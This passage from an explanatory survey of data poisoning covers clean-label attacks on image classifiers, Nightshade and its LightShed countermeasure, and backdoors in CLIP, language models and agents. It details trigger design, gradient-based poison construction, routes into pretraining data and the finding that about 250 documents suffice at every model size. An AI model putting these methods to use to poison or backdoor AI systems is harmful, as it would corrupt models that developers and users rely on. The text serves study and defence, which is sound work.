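If every poison image has a positive score, so does the target. The attacker doesn't need to know $w$ or $a$. All the possible weighted averages fill a shape called a convex polytope, with the poison embeddings at its corners, and the target can be anywhere inside it.

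The attacker optimises the images against several surrogates at once, so that the target lies in or near the polytope in each of them, with weights that can differ between surrogates. Zhu and colleagues used 18 surrogates from six architectures, with dropout, which switches off random neurons and so varies the networks slightly at every step. They altered five ship images in a fine-tuning set of 500, within a bound of 25.5/255, and tried to make networks classify 50 frogs as ships. When the victim networks kept their extractors (the layers that compute the embedding) frozen, the attack succeeded at least about half the time in most cases. Feature collision with the same surrogates never succeeded more than 50% of the time.

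When the victims retrained every layer, almost no attacks succeeded. Zhu and colleagues then applied the polytope condition at several layers of each surrogate, which raised the success rate above 60% on victims that shared an architecture with a surrogate. The attack still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet, which differed more from the surrogates.

The polytope method also has a weakness in its objective, which stops improving once the target is just inside the polytope. A small difference between surrogate and victim can then put the target outside again. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) pulls the target to the centre by fixing all the weights at $1/k$ for $k$ poison images. Zhu and colleagues had left the weights free to make the poison easier to construct, but finding the weights took about 15 of the 17 GPU-hours needed to make five poison images. Fixing them made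 the attack 11 to 12 times as fast and raised the average success rate by 7.44% on frozen extractors and by 26.75% when the victim retrained every layer.

An attacker may not know which photograph of an object the victim's system will process. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore optimised the poison for several photographs of the same object. Against frozen extractors, this poison succeeded on 49.56% of new photographs of that object, an improvement of more than 16% over poison made from a single photograph, with no extra poison images.

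### Gradient matching

An attacker who controlled the labels could add a copy of the target with the wrong label, like Alparslan's false row. Training on that copy would move the network's weights in a particular direction. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) created correctly labelled images that move the weights in nearly the same direction.

Let $g_t$ be the gradient, with respect to the network's weights, of the loss on the target with the wrong label. Let $g_p$ be the sum of the gradients for the poison images with their correct labels. The attacker minimises

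$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot g_p}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|},$$

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. If the victim takes a small training step of size $\alpha$ against $g_p$, the loss on the target with the wrong label changes by about $-\alpha\, g_t \cdot g_p$. As long as the angle is less than 90 degrees, fitting the poison images makes the wrong label more likely. The formula for transfer by Demontis and colleagues also contains a cosine between gradients, but those describe how the loss changes with the poison's features.

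The attack goes as follows:

1. Train a network on clean data and keep its weights fixed.
2. Pick training images from the class that the target should end up in, and add random changes within the bound.
3. Adjust the pixels to reduce the angle, bring any change that exceeds the bound back to it, and repeat for 250 steps.
4. Start again from other random changes, eight times in all, and keep the best set.

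The attacker matches the gradients at only one set of weights, but the victim's weights change throughout training, so the match may not hold. Geiping and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity while training a ResNet-18 and found that it stayed positive on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data.

Because the attack skips the victim's training, it is fast enough for ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs. It took less than four GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 500 GPU-days or more for MetaPoison. That earlier attack differentiates through several training steps on many networks. With 0.05% of ImageNet poisoned at 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch predicted the attacker's label 80% of the time.

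That percentage makes the attack look easier than it is. All the poison images come from one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and an average class makes up 0.1% of the data, so the attacker altered about half the images in that class.

Geiping and colleagues also tried the older objectives on networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the data. On ResNet-18, with a bound of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time, the Bullseye objective 4% and feature collision 1%. On a six-layer network, with a looser bound of 32/255, the rates were 86%, 79% and 53%. The older objectives can therefore work without a frozen extractor, but their higher success rates on the second network could come from its shallower depth, the looser bound or both.

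### Triggers with correct labels

Backdoors like BadNets relied on false labels. When the labels are correct, the network can predict them from the image's content alone, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

The loan model from the discussion of backdoors can show the size of this effect. It refused the attacker's applications with a score of −3, and six mislabelled rows containing an unusual code were enough to break even. Suppose the attacker can now add the code only to applications that deserve approval, which already score 3. The model fits them well, so they barely push up the code's weight $w$, and the equation for $m$ rows becomes

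$$m\,\sigma(-3-w) = w.$$

The break-even point is still $w = 3$, but reaching it now takes 1,214 rows. If the attacker could alter the other features so that these rows scored 0 without the code, 64 rows would be enough.

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) used small perturbations or a generative model to make correctly labelled images hard to classify, so that the network would rely on the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reproduced the attack with and without such perturbations, and used more poison samples in the version without them to make it effective. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label backdoors generally need a higher poisoning rate than those with false labels and still succeed less often.

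*Checkerboard* (2026) weakens that rule. It describes a fixed trigger computed from a formula, without a surrogate or any training data. With 20 poison images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 and a bound of 10/255, the trigger had a success rate of 95.72% in the best reported case. This shows that a clean-label backdoor doesn't always require much poison or knowledge of the model.

### Unlearnable images

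People can also poison their own photographs to stop others from training useful models on them. *Unlearnable Examples* (2021) introduced a method that adds noise to make the training loss as small as possible. In simplified form, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta}\,\min_{\delta}\,\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $f_\theta$ for its prediction and $\delta_i$ for the noise on image $i$. The usual availability attack looks for poison that raises the victim's loss on clean data. Here the noise lowers the loss on the training images themselves. Once a network can predict the labels from the noise, the remaining loss is close to zero, and training has almost no reason to learn what the faces look like. New photographs don't contain the noise, so the network does badly on them.

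The noise can be the same for all images in a class or different for each image. Shared noise works like a trigger that appears in every training image of the class but in no test image. The noise can cover the whole image or only a small patch. A case study also applied the method to face recognition. The method needs far more control over the training data than most availability attacks, because a developer with enough clean photographs of the same people could still train a model on those.

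A developer can also break the protection with adversarial training, which means altering every training image within a bound to raise the loss as much as possible, then training on the result. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that these alterations restore the loss that the noise had removed, so the network starts learning from the content again. The paper proposes noise that keeps the loss low even after the alterations. However, adversarial training also reduces the network's accuracy on ordinary images.

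### What changes when the set-up changes

The success rates above come from different networks, bounds and training methods, so they don't show which attack is strongest. In the benchmark *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020, published at a conference in 2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues recreated four attacks in their original set-ups, then changed one condition at a time. They generally ran 100 trials for each result. One was the hidden-trigger attack, which uses feature collision to match poison images to images with a patch. The patch appears only at test time.

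| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent trigger | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimiser, normalised and augmented data | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Bound of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network pretrained on different data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
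| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% | – | – |

The convex polytope attack had used ResNet-18 from the start, and the original test of the label-consistent trigger used different architectures for the victim and the surrogate. The tighter perturbation bound mattered partly because some of the original poison was not really clean-label. In one example, feature collision had made a cat unrecognisable.

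Data augmentation randomly flips and crops the training images, so the victim rarely trains on the exact pixels the attacker optimised. Schwarzschild and colleagues also report that networks were harder to poison when trained with stochastic gradient descent than with Adam, the optimiser (the method that updates the weights) used in the original tests. Their figures support this only for the convex polytope attack. With augmentation, that attack's success rate was 37% under Adam and 12% (19% in their main text) under stochastic gradient descent, while feature collision's rose from 42% to 51%.

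Augmentation is a weaker defence if the attacker expects it. When Geiping and colleagues added it to the victim's training, the success rate of gradient matching fell from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose to 91.25% when they also randomly flipped and cropped the poison images while optimising them. Each figure comes from only ten targets, but the recovery is too large to be due to chance.

An attack's success rate at one dataset size is a poor guide to its success rate at another, even when the same percentage of the data is poisoned. With 1% of images poisoned, the convex polytope attack succeeded every time on a dataset of 500 images but only 26% of the time on one of 50,000. The label-consistent trigger's success rate instead rose from 6% to 92% between those sizes.

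Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested all the attacks under the same conditions, with a perturbation bound of 8/255, data augmentation, and 1% of the training images poisoned. The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The attacker always knew one ResNet-18. In the from-scratch tests, the victims were split equally among ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG11.

| Attack | Frozen extractor, known | Frozen extractor, unknown | Trained from scratch |
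|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Label-consistent trigger | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

Bullseye Polytope lost its main advantage when the extractor was unknown, but the attacker had only one surrogate in this test. More surrogates and more poison can make up for much of the missing knowledge. When 250 of the 2,500 fine-tuning images were poison, feature collision succeeded on unknown extractors 17% of the time with one surrogate architecture and 69% with several. The convex polytope attack succeeded only 37% of the time with several, so its looser condition was not an advantage with this much poison.

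Gradient matching succeeded on 45% of the ResNet-18 victims, 25% of the MobileNetV2 victims and 8% of the VGG11 victims. In their own run of the benchmark, Geiping and colleagues optimised the poison against two networks of each architecture, and the success rates were 49%, 38% and 35% respectively. The attacker doesn't need to know which of the three architectures the victim will choose, but that architecture has to be among those the poison is optimised against.

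On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Bullseye Polytope succeeded against 44% of networks trained from scratch and gradient matching against 32%. Each figure comes from 25 trials, so the difference could be due to chance. The attacker knew the victim's architecture.

Poisoning even 1% of a dataset could be hard to do by posting images online. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. An attacker who controlled 10% of one class in a dataset of 1,000 equally sized classes would control only 0.01% of the data.

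### Why some target images are easier

The benchmark averaged results over random targets, which hides differences between them. As the attacks on planes showed, images that clean networks often get wrong during training are the easiest to poison. Xu and colleagues used ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), the share of correct predictions for a target $x_t$ across 100 clean networks and 40 passes through the data. Gradient matching succeeded 22% of the time on a photograph of a car with an EPA of 0.9988, and 99% of the time on another car with an EPA of 0.0275.

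Clean networks nearly always misclassified the second car anyway, so the attacker had little to change. In a later comparison, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of target and wrong label because the clean network already predicted that label. But the score also separates more vulnerable images from less vulnerable ones among those that a trained network classifies correctly. Among planes that the final network recognised with more than 98% confidence, the attack succeeded 47% of the time when the average EPA was 0.996 and 91% when it was 0.925. The final confidence was slightly higher in the more vulnerable group, so a defender who looked only at the finished network would miss the difference.

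EPA is better at finding extreme cases than at ranking ordinary ones. Across 200 randomly chosen planes, its correlation with attack success was −0.14 for gradient matching and −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope.

EPA also ignores which wrong label the attacker wants. To take this into account, Xu and colleagues computed the gradient $g$ of the loss on the target with the wrong label $y_p$, and found the smallest step that changes the prediction of a clean network with weights $w_c$:

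$$\delta = \min\{\eta > 0 : f(x_t;\, w_c - \eta g) = y_p\}.$$

For ships, the average distance was 0.085 for the easiest wrong label, where attacks succeeded 93% of the time, and 0.119 for the hardest, where they succeeded 67% of the time. The easiest label had the shorter distance in all ten classes except cats and horses.

The choice of target matters more when the attacker can poison less of the training data. With 1% of the data poisoned, attacks on dogs succeeded 96% of the time for images with high EPA and 99% for those with low EPA. With 0.1% poisoned, the rates were 26% and 66%.

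The pattern held on another architecture, VGG-13, where gradient matching succeeded every time on low-EPA images but only 9% or 22% of the time on high-EPA ones, depending on which wrong label the attacker chose. It did not hold on TinyImageNet, where for one wrong label the attack succeeded on 66% of high-EPA images and only 25% of low-EPA ones. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 training images per class were too few for the networks to learn the classes well, which made their predictions during training too erratic to be informative. A defender with a small dataset therefore can't rely on EPA to choose which images to protect.

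## What changes when a model learns from captions or generates images?

In a clean-label attack, the attacker hides the poison in the pixels because someone else labels the pictures. Many newer image models have no labellers and learn instead from pictures and captions that software collects from the web. Whoever publishes a picture usually writes its caption too, so an attacker can simply attach false text to it.

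### Captions as labels

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One, $f$, turns a picture into an embedding, and the other, $g$, turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of matching pictures and captions together and pushes the others apart. For a picture $a_i$ with caption $b_i$ in a batch of $n$ pairs, the loss is roughly

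$$-\log \frac{e^{f(a_i)\cdot g(b_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f(a_i)\cdot g(b_j)}},$$

which falls as the picture matches its own caption better than the other captions. The caption does the job of a label, but there is no fixed list of classes. To classify a new picture, a developer embeds sentences such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and picks the one closest to the picture. This is zero-shot classification. Developers can also train an ordinary linear classifier on the picture embeddings.

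In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) presented the first attacks on contrastive models that learn from captioned images. They trained an open-source version of CLIP on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. For a targeted attack, they added several copies of one image, each with a different caption about the wrong class, such as basketball. They found these captions by searching the training data for the class name.

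The captions have to vary because the model can fit a false pair in two ways. It can move the picture's embedding towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or move the caption's embedding towards the picture's. When one picture is paired with many different captions, moving the picture's embedding is easier than moving the embeddings of all the captions.

With three false pairs among the 3 million, the model put the target picture in the attacker's chosen class 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible classes. On a different dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 false pairs succeeded 20% of the time. The dataset's size seems to have mattered, since five times as many false pairs achieved half the success rate, although Carlini and Terzis conclude that the larger dataset wasn't much harder to poison.

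Three pairs can be enough because no clean pair contains the target picture, so nothing in the training data contradicts the false captions. Training also went through the data 30 times, so the model trained on false pairs 90 times. The attack resembles Alparslan's false copy of a table row. Carlini and Terzis contrast their poisoning budget with the roughly 1% that earlier clean-label attacks needed. Part of that gap is probably because the earlier attacks had to keep their labels correct.

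To plant a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis added a small chequered square to many different pictures and paired them with captions about the target class. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded half the time in zero-shot classification. The model gave similar embeddings to pictures that contained the square, with a similarity of 0.78 between two such pictures, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pictures. The backdoor sometimes worked on the zero-shot classifier but not on a linear classifier trained on the embeddings. Carlini and Terzis did not explain why.

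Adding 300 poisoned pairs to 50,000 clean ones or to 3 million produced about equally strong backdoors. With 75 poisoned pairs, the backdoor weakened once the dataset reached 2 million pairs. Larger models were easier to attack. A network with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million did every time.

Later attacks have used subtler triggers. In *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025), the trigger is something the pictures already show, so the attacker adds unaltered pictures of it with the target label. This attacker controls the whole training process, unlike someone who only posts pictures online. A survey by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describes a backdoor that is triggered by a mismatch between picture and text, such as a wrong colour. It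 also covers Shadowcast, a 2024 attack that gives pictures of one concept embeddings like those of another, so that a model that answers in text describes the wrong thing.

### The budget for one concept

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion also learn from pairs of pictures and captions. During training, software adds noise to a picture, and the network learns to remove it with the help of the caption. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt.

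Text-to-image generators train on so many pictures that poisoning even 1% of them would take millions of samples. But an attacker who wants to spoil only a generator's pictures of dogs has to outweigh just the clean training pictures of dogs. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a widely used set of 600 million image-caption pairs. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in less than 0.04% of the captions, and even "dog" appeared in only about 0.1%.

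The next table shows what 100 poison samples amount to in three training runs, if 0.1% of the clean pictures show dogs.

| Training run | Clean pictures | Clean pictures of dogs | Poison per 100 clean pictures | Poison per 100 clean pictures of dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator, from scratch | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Update of a trained generator | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |
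| Large generator, from scratch | 600 million | 600,000 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |

Shan and colleagues ran experiments of the first two sizes. They started with the simplest attack, which pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs. On the small generator, 500 such pairs spoiled 77% of the pictures generated for the poisoned word, and 1,000 spoiled 92%. But a filter that scores how well each caption fits its picture caught 89% of the false pairs.

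### How Nightshade works

Nightshade makes the caption agree with the picture as a person sees it and disagree with the picture's features inside the generator:

1. Choose captions that are clearly about dogs, together with their real photographs.
2. Ask a public generator for "a photo of a cat" several times. These pictures are the anchors.
3. Alter each dog photograph slightly, so that its features match those of an anchor.

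The third step is close to feature collision, with a caption instead of a label and a limit on how different the photograph may look to a person. The altered photograph still looks like a dog, but the generator learns to produce cat features for the word "dog".

Real photographs of dogs differ in breed, pose and background, so their effects on the generator's weights partly cancel. The anchors are all typical cats, so the poison samples push the weights in much the same direction. Perturbations from Glaze, an earlier tool by the same group, needed about 800 samples to have the same effect as about 100 Nightshade samples.

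Shan and colleagues targeted 91 objects and 30 art styles. They trained a small generator from scratch on 1 million image-caption pairs and updated three existing ones, Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pairs each. An attack counted as successful if a CLIP classifier assigned the generated picture to any concept other than the one in the prompt. Clean generators produced such mismatches less than 8% of the time. Fifty poison samples gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%.

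The attack needs more poisoned samples when the training data has more clean pictures of the concept. On the small generator, the number of poisoned samples needed for 90% success grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the concept and related concepts, and averaged 2% of that number. If that ratio held for a large generator trained from scratch, poisoning "dog" would take at least 12,000 samples. The figure of about 100 for Stable Diffusion XL comes from updating an already trained model, where the poison probably had to compete with only about 100 new pictures of dogs. A backdoor with a rare trigger avoids this competition because clean examples seldom contain the trigger.

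### Other generators and other words

Nightshade poison built on one generator also worked on others. With 200 poison samples, the success rate was 87% to 96% when the attacker and victim used the same generator, and 72% to 90% when they used different ones. Targeted attacks on image classifiers transferred much less well. This may be partly because Nightshade's attack is easier to achieve, since any picture that isn't a dog counts as a success when the prompt asks for a dog.

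The damage spreads to related concepts, so users can't avoid it by choosing another word. The table shows the attack's success rates on Stable Diffusion XL by the distance between the text embeddings of the poisoned concept and the concept in the prompt.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group | 100 poison samples | 300 poison samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
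| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Poisoning "dog" also affected "puppy" and "husky", and poisoning "fantasy art" affected prompts that named the fantasy painter Michael Whelan.

When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts with 100 samples each, Stable Diffusion XL became worse at everything, including prompts that nobody had attacked. This attack used 25,000 poison samples, or one for every four clean pictures in the update, far more than the attacks on single words. The generator trained from scratch needed 500 poisoned concepts for similar damage.

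### Filters, new captions and purification

Shan and colleagues tested several ways of cleaning the training data, assuming that the developer knew how Nightshade worked. The caption filter that had caught 89% of the simple false pairs caught only 47% of Nightshade's, and it also discarded 10% of the clean pictures. Removing the pictures with the highest training loss also caught 47%. That left about 159 of the 300 poison samples, which was still enough for the attack to work.

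Developers can also replace all the captions with ones written by a captioning model. This should work against the simple attack, since the model would describe a picture of a cat as a cat. It was less effective against the attack that uses altered photographs. BLIP, the captioning model that Shan and colleagues used, often described the altered dog photographs as dogs, which recreated the false pairs, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6%. Shan and colleagues concede that a filter or captioning model built for the purpose might do better.

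Another approach is to remove the perturbation. *GLEAN* (2024) recounts an early attack on Glaze, in which researchers cleaned protected pictures by adding noise and then removing it. The Glaze team replied that this lowered picture quality, and released a version meant to resist the attack. *GLEAN* then reported promising results against that version.

In August 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues published the strongest evidence against Nightshade. In *LightShed*, they used the public tools to make as many poisoned pictures as they needed and trained a detector on them. The detector caught 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. None of the defences in the Nightshade study had been trained this way. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed suppresses a picture's content and amplifies the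 pattern on top of it. LightShed then estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, leaving a cleaned picture for training. A new version of Nightshade might escape the detector at first, but anyone could download that version and train a new detector on its output.

### Poisoning as protection

Shan and colleagues built Nightshade for artists and other image owners. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* describes a conversation between Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's creators, and an artist named Ortiz, who wanted a tool that would produce bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days.

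The argument for Nightshade is that artists have few other options. They can ask companies not to collect their work, but companies can ignore the request, and artists usually can't tell when they do. Nightshade makes ignoring the request risky, because a developer who discovers the damage may have to revert to an older version of the model. It could suit individual artists particularly well, since an artist who publishes most of the pictures associated with their name controls most of the data for that concept.

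Critics object that the damage also reaches people who did nothing wrong. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that spreading bad data adds to the errors that critics of AI already complain about, and notes that large companies filter their data while systems in hospitals and banks often have fewer checks. That concern applies more to false medical or financial information than to altered drawings, but because the effects of poisoning spread to related concepts, one artist's poison can spoil prompts about another's work.

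A more practical objection is that the protection may not last. Shan and colleagues argued that even a perfect detector would help artists, because developers would leave the detected pictures out of their training data. LightShed undermines this argument, since a developer can use it to clean the pictures and then train on them. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says that such tools offer "only a false sense of protection". Nightshade can still deter a developer who collects pictures carelessly, but it probably won't stop one who is determined to use them.

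### Changing which features occur together

LightShed works because Nightshade leaves a pattern in each picture. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) describes an attack that leaves no such pattern. It changes how often two features appear together in a generator's output without changing how often each one appears.

In their main example, the attacker replaces photographs in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, with other real photographs. For every 100 faces, the largest possible change is:

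| Faces | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Male, high cheekbones | 13 | 42 |
| Male, without high cheekbones | 29 | 0 |
| Not male, high cheekbones | 32 | 3 |
| Not male, without high cheekbones | 26 | 55 |

Both datasets contain 42 male faces and 45 with high cheekbones, so checking each feature separately shows no difference. But the correlation between the two features rises from about −0.25 to 0.94, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 is the maximum.

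In general, the attacker adds a share $\varepsilon$ of the dataset to each of the two groups in which the features agree, and takes the same share from each of the other two. If the features were unrelated and each occurred in half the pictures, the correlation becomes $4\varepsilon$. Replacing 10% of the data ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) therefore gives a correlation of only 0.2. The attack needs far more poison than Nightshade because it has to change a pattern across the whole dataset. The CelebA example replaces 58% of the photographs. In a test with a different pair of features, the effect became statistically significant once the attacker controlled more than 10% of the data.

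Mohus and colleagues trained ten clean and ten poisoned generators for each set-up. With a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to make pictures and another to tell them from real ones, poisoning raised the correlation between cheekbones and sex in the generated faces from −0.14 to 0.44. With a diffusion model, the correlation rose from −0.06 to 0.16. The generators reproduced only part of the change in the training data. On pictures of food, the attack raised the correlation between vanilla extract and baking soda from 0 to 0.28, but barely changed the one between olive oil and eggs.

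The frequency of each feature didn't change significantly in any of the tests on faces. In Mohus and colleagues' significance tests, picture quality got worse for the GAN with both pairs of facial features, although they report that it held up. Quality didn't change significantly for the diffusion model. A developer would have trouble noticing either result without a clean generator for comparison.

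As a defence, they suggest measuring the association between every pair of labelled features and examining the strongest. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. It is harder to tell a planted association from a real one, such as a disease that is more common in one sex. The check also misses any feature that nobody has labelled. A small set of trusted data would help distinguish planted associations from real ones, but Mohus and colleagues doubt that developers can often be sure of having such data.

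## How does poisoning text work, and does a larger language model need more of it?

Most attacks on pictures hide the poison in small changes to many pixels. Text can't be changed this way because a language model splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up an embedding for each one. An attacker has to replace whole tokens, and a reader can see the change.

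In other ways, text is easier to poison. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Its loss on a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The document supplies both the inputs and the right answers, so whoever writes it also writes its labels.

### Choosing words with a gradient

The simplest way to plant a backdoor in text is to write examples that contain the trigger phrase and the output the attacker wants. A defender who suspects a phrase can then search the training data for it. In 2021, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues described a way to make poison samples that never mention the phrase. In outline, it works like this:

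1. Collect some inputs that contain the trigger phrase, and pair them with the output the attacker wants.
2. Write poison samples that contain the phrase, simulate a training step on them with a surrogate model, and measure the loss on the inputs from step 1.
3. Compute how that loss would change if the embedding of each token in the poison moved slightly.
4. Replace the words of the phrase with other tokens that keep the loss low, and repeat.

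If $g$ is the gradient with respect to one token's embedding $e$, replacing that token with one whose embedding is $e'$ changes the loss by about

$$(e' - e)\cdot g.$$

For example, suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with $g = (2, -1)$ and $e = (0.5, 0.5)$. A token at $(0.1, 0.9)$ would change the loss by $-0.4 \times 2 + 0.4 \times (-1) = -1.2$, and one at $(0.6, 0.1)$ would change it by $+0.6$, so the attacker prefers the first token. One matrix multiplication can score the whole vocabulary this way.

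The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and a new word is a large one, so the attacker has to test the best candidates directly. The method also picks words for their effect on training rather than their meaning, which can produce odd sentences. Like other optimised poisoning methods, it needs a surrogate model that resembles the victim model.

### Triggers in text

A rare word or string is the easiest trigger for a model to learn but the easiest to notice. A whole sentence can look natural if it suits the context. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al.) lists less visible triggers from earlier work, including sentences rewritten to follow a grammatical template, text in a particular style, and punctuation marks.

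Sentence structure and style are hard to spot as triggers because every word is ordinary. But some clean text will match the trigger by chance, so the attacker needs more poison, as in the loan example. Rewriting an input to fit a template can also change its meaning. The attacker may not need to rewrite anything, though. Souly and colleagues point out that a backdoor could target a social group whose members write in a similar way.

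Some triggers reach the model without any action by the attacker. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two triggers in agents, meaning language models that run commands on a computer. One was a string of symbols that the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page, and the other was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on the targeted company's machines. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) used as its trigger the year in the agent's background instructions, which the user doesn't type and may never see. The table also includes the length trigger from *MetaBackdoor*, which the researchers tested on news classification, logical inference and general knowledge.

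| Trigger | How noticeable it is | What supplies it | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string (Hu and colleagues) | An odd row of symbols | The attacker | 10.5% |
| File path (Hu and colleagues) | Looks normal | The user's own request | 92.7% |
| Year (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Looks normal | The system date | At least 99.6% |
| Length (*MetaBackdoor*) | No suspicious word | Any text of the right length | 91% with 90 poison samples |

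These figures can't be used to rank the triggers because they come from different tasks and amounts of poison. Hu and colleagues also counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. Even their own comparison isn't quite fair to the rare string, because the prompts with file paths asked the agent to set something up, which could plausibly involve downloading a script. They excluded such requests from the tests of the rare string.

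A good backdoor must also not activate on text that only resembles its trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned one model with 100 poison samples so that a three-word phrase would make it answer harmful requests. It answered 96% of the requests that contained the phrase and behaved normally for 93% of those that contained a similar phrase.

### Where the attacker's text enters training

Developers usually train a language model in several stages. After pretraining, the model goes through instruction tuning, where it learns from questions paired with good answers. In preference training, people choose between two answers to the same question, and developers train the model to give answers like the chosen ones.

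| Stage | What the attacker can write | What the attacker usually can't control |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Whole documents on the public web | Which documents the developer keeps, and all later training |
| Instruction tuning | Questions and answers, as a contractor or contributor | The rest of the dataset and the training settings |
| Preference training | The choice between two answers, and sometimes the question | How strongly the choice affects the final model |

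Almost anyone can attempt to poison pretraining data, but most of what they publish won't reach the model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that text planted in the comments on a web page has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training data. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would have to post on about 192,000 pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automated commenting. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could also alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of DOLMA, a common pretraining dataset.

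During instruction tuning, the attacker needs access to a smaller and more closely managed dataset, but can show the model exactly how to respond. Wan and colleagues showed in 2023 that 100 poison samples could make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative. Preference data give the attacker less direct control. False choices resemble flipped labels, and in one common method they affect a separate model that scores answers to guide the language model's training. Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that an attacker can still use such data to plant a phrase that unlocks harmful answers.

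### 250 documents at every size

Until 2025, studies of poisoning in pretraining generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data. One study used 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Under this assumption, an attack should get harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text.

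In October 2025, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether the number of documents mattered instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

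Souly and colleagues used a harmless backdoor, intended to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test the backdoor, they had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. A value of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

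Adding 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The next table shows how small a share of the training data those 250 documents were for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
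| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

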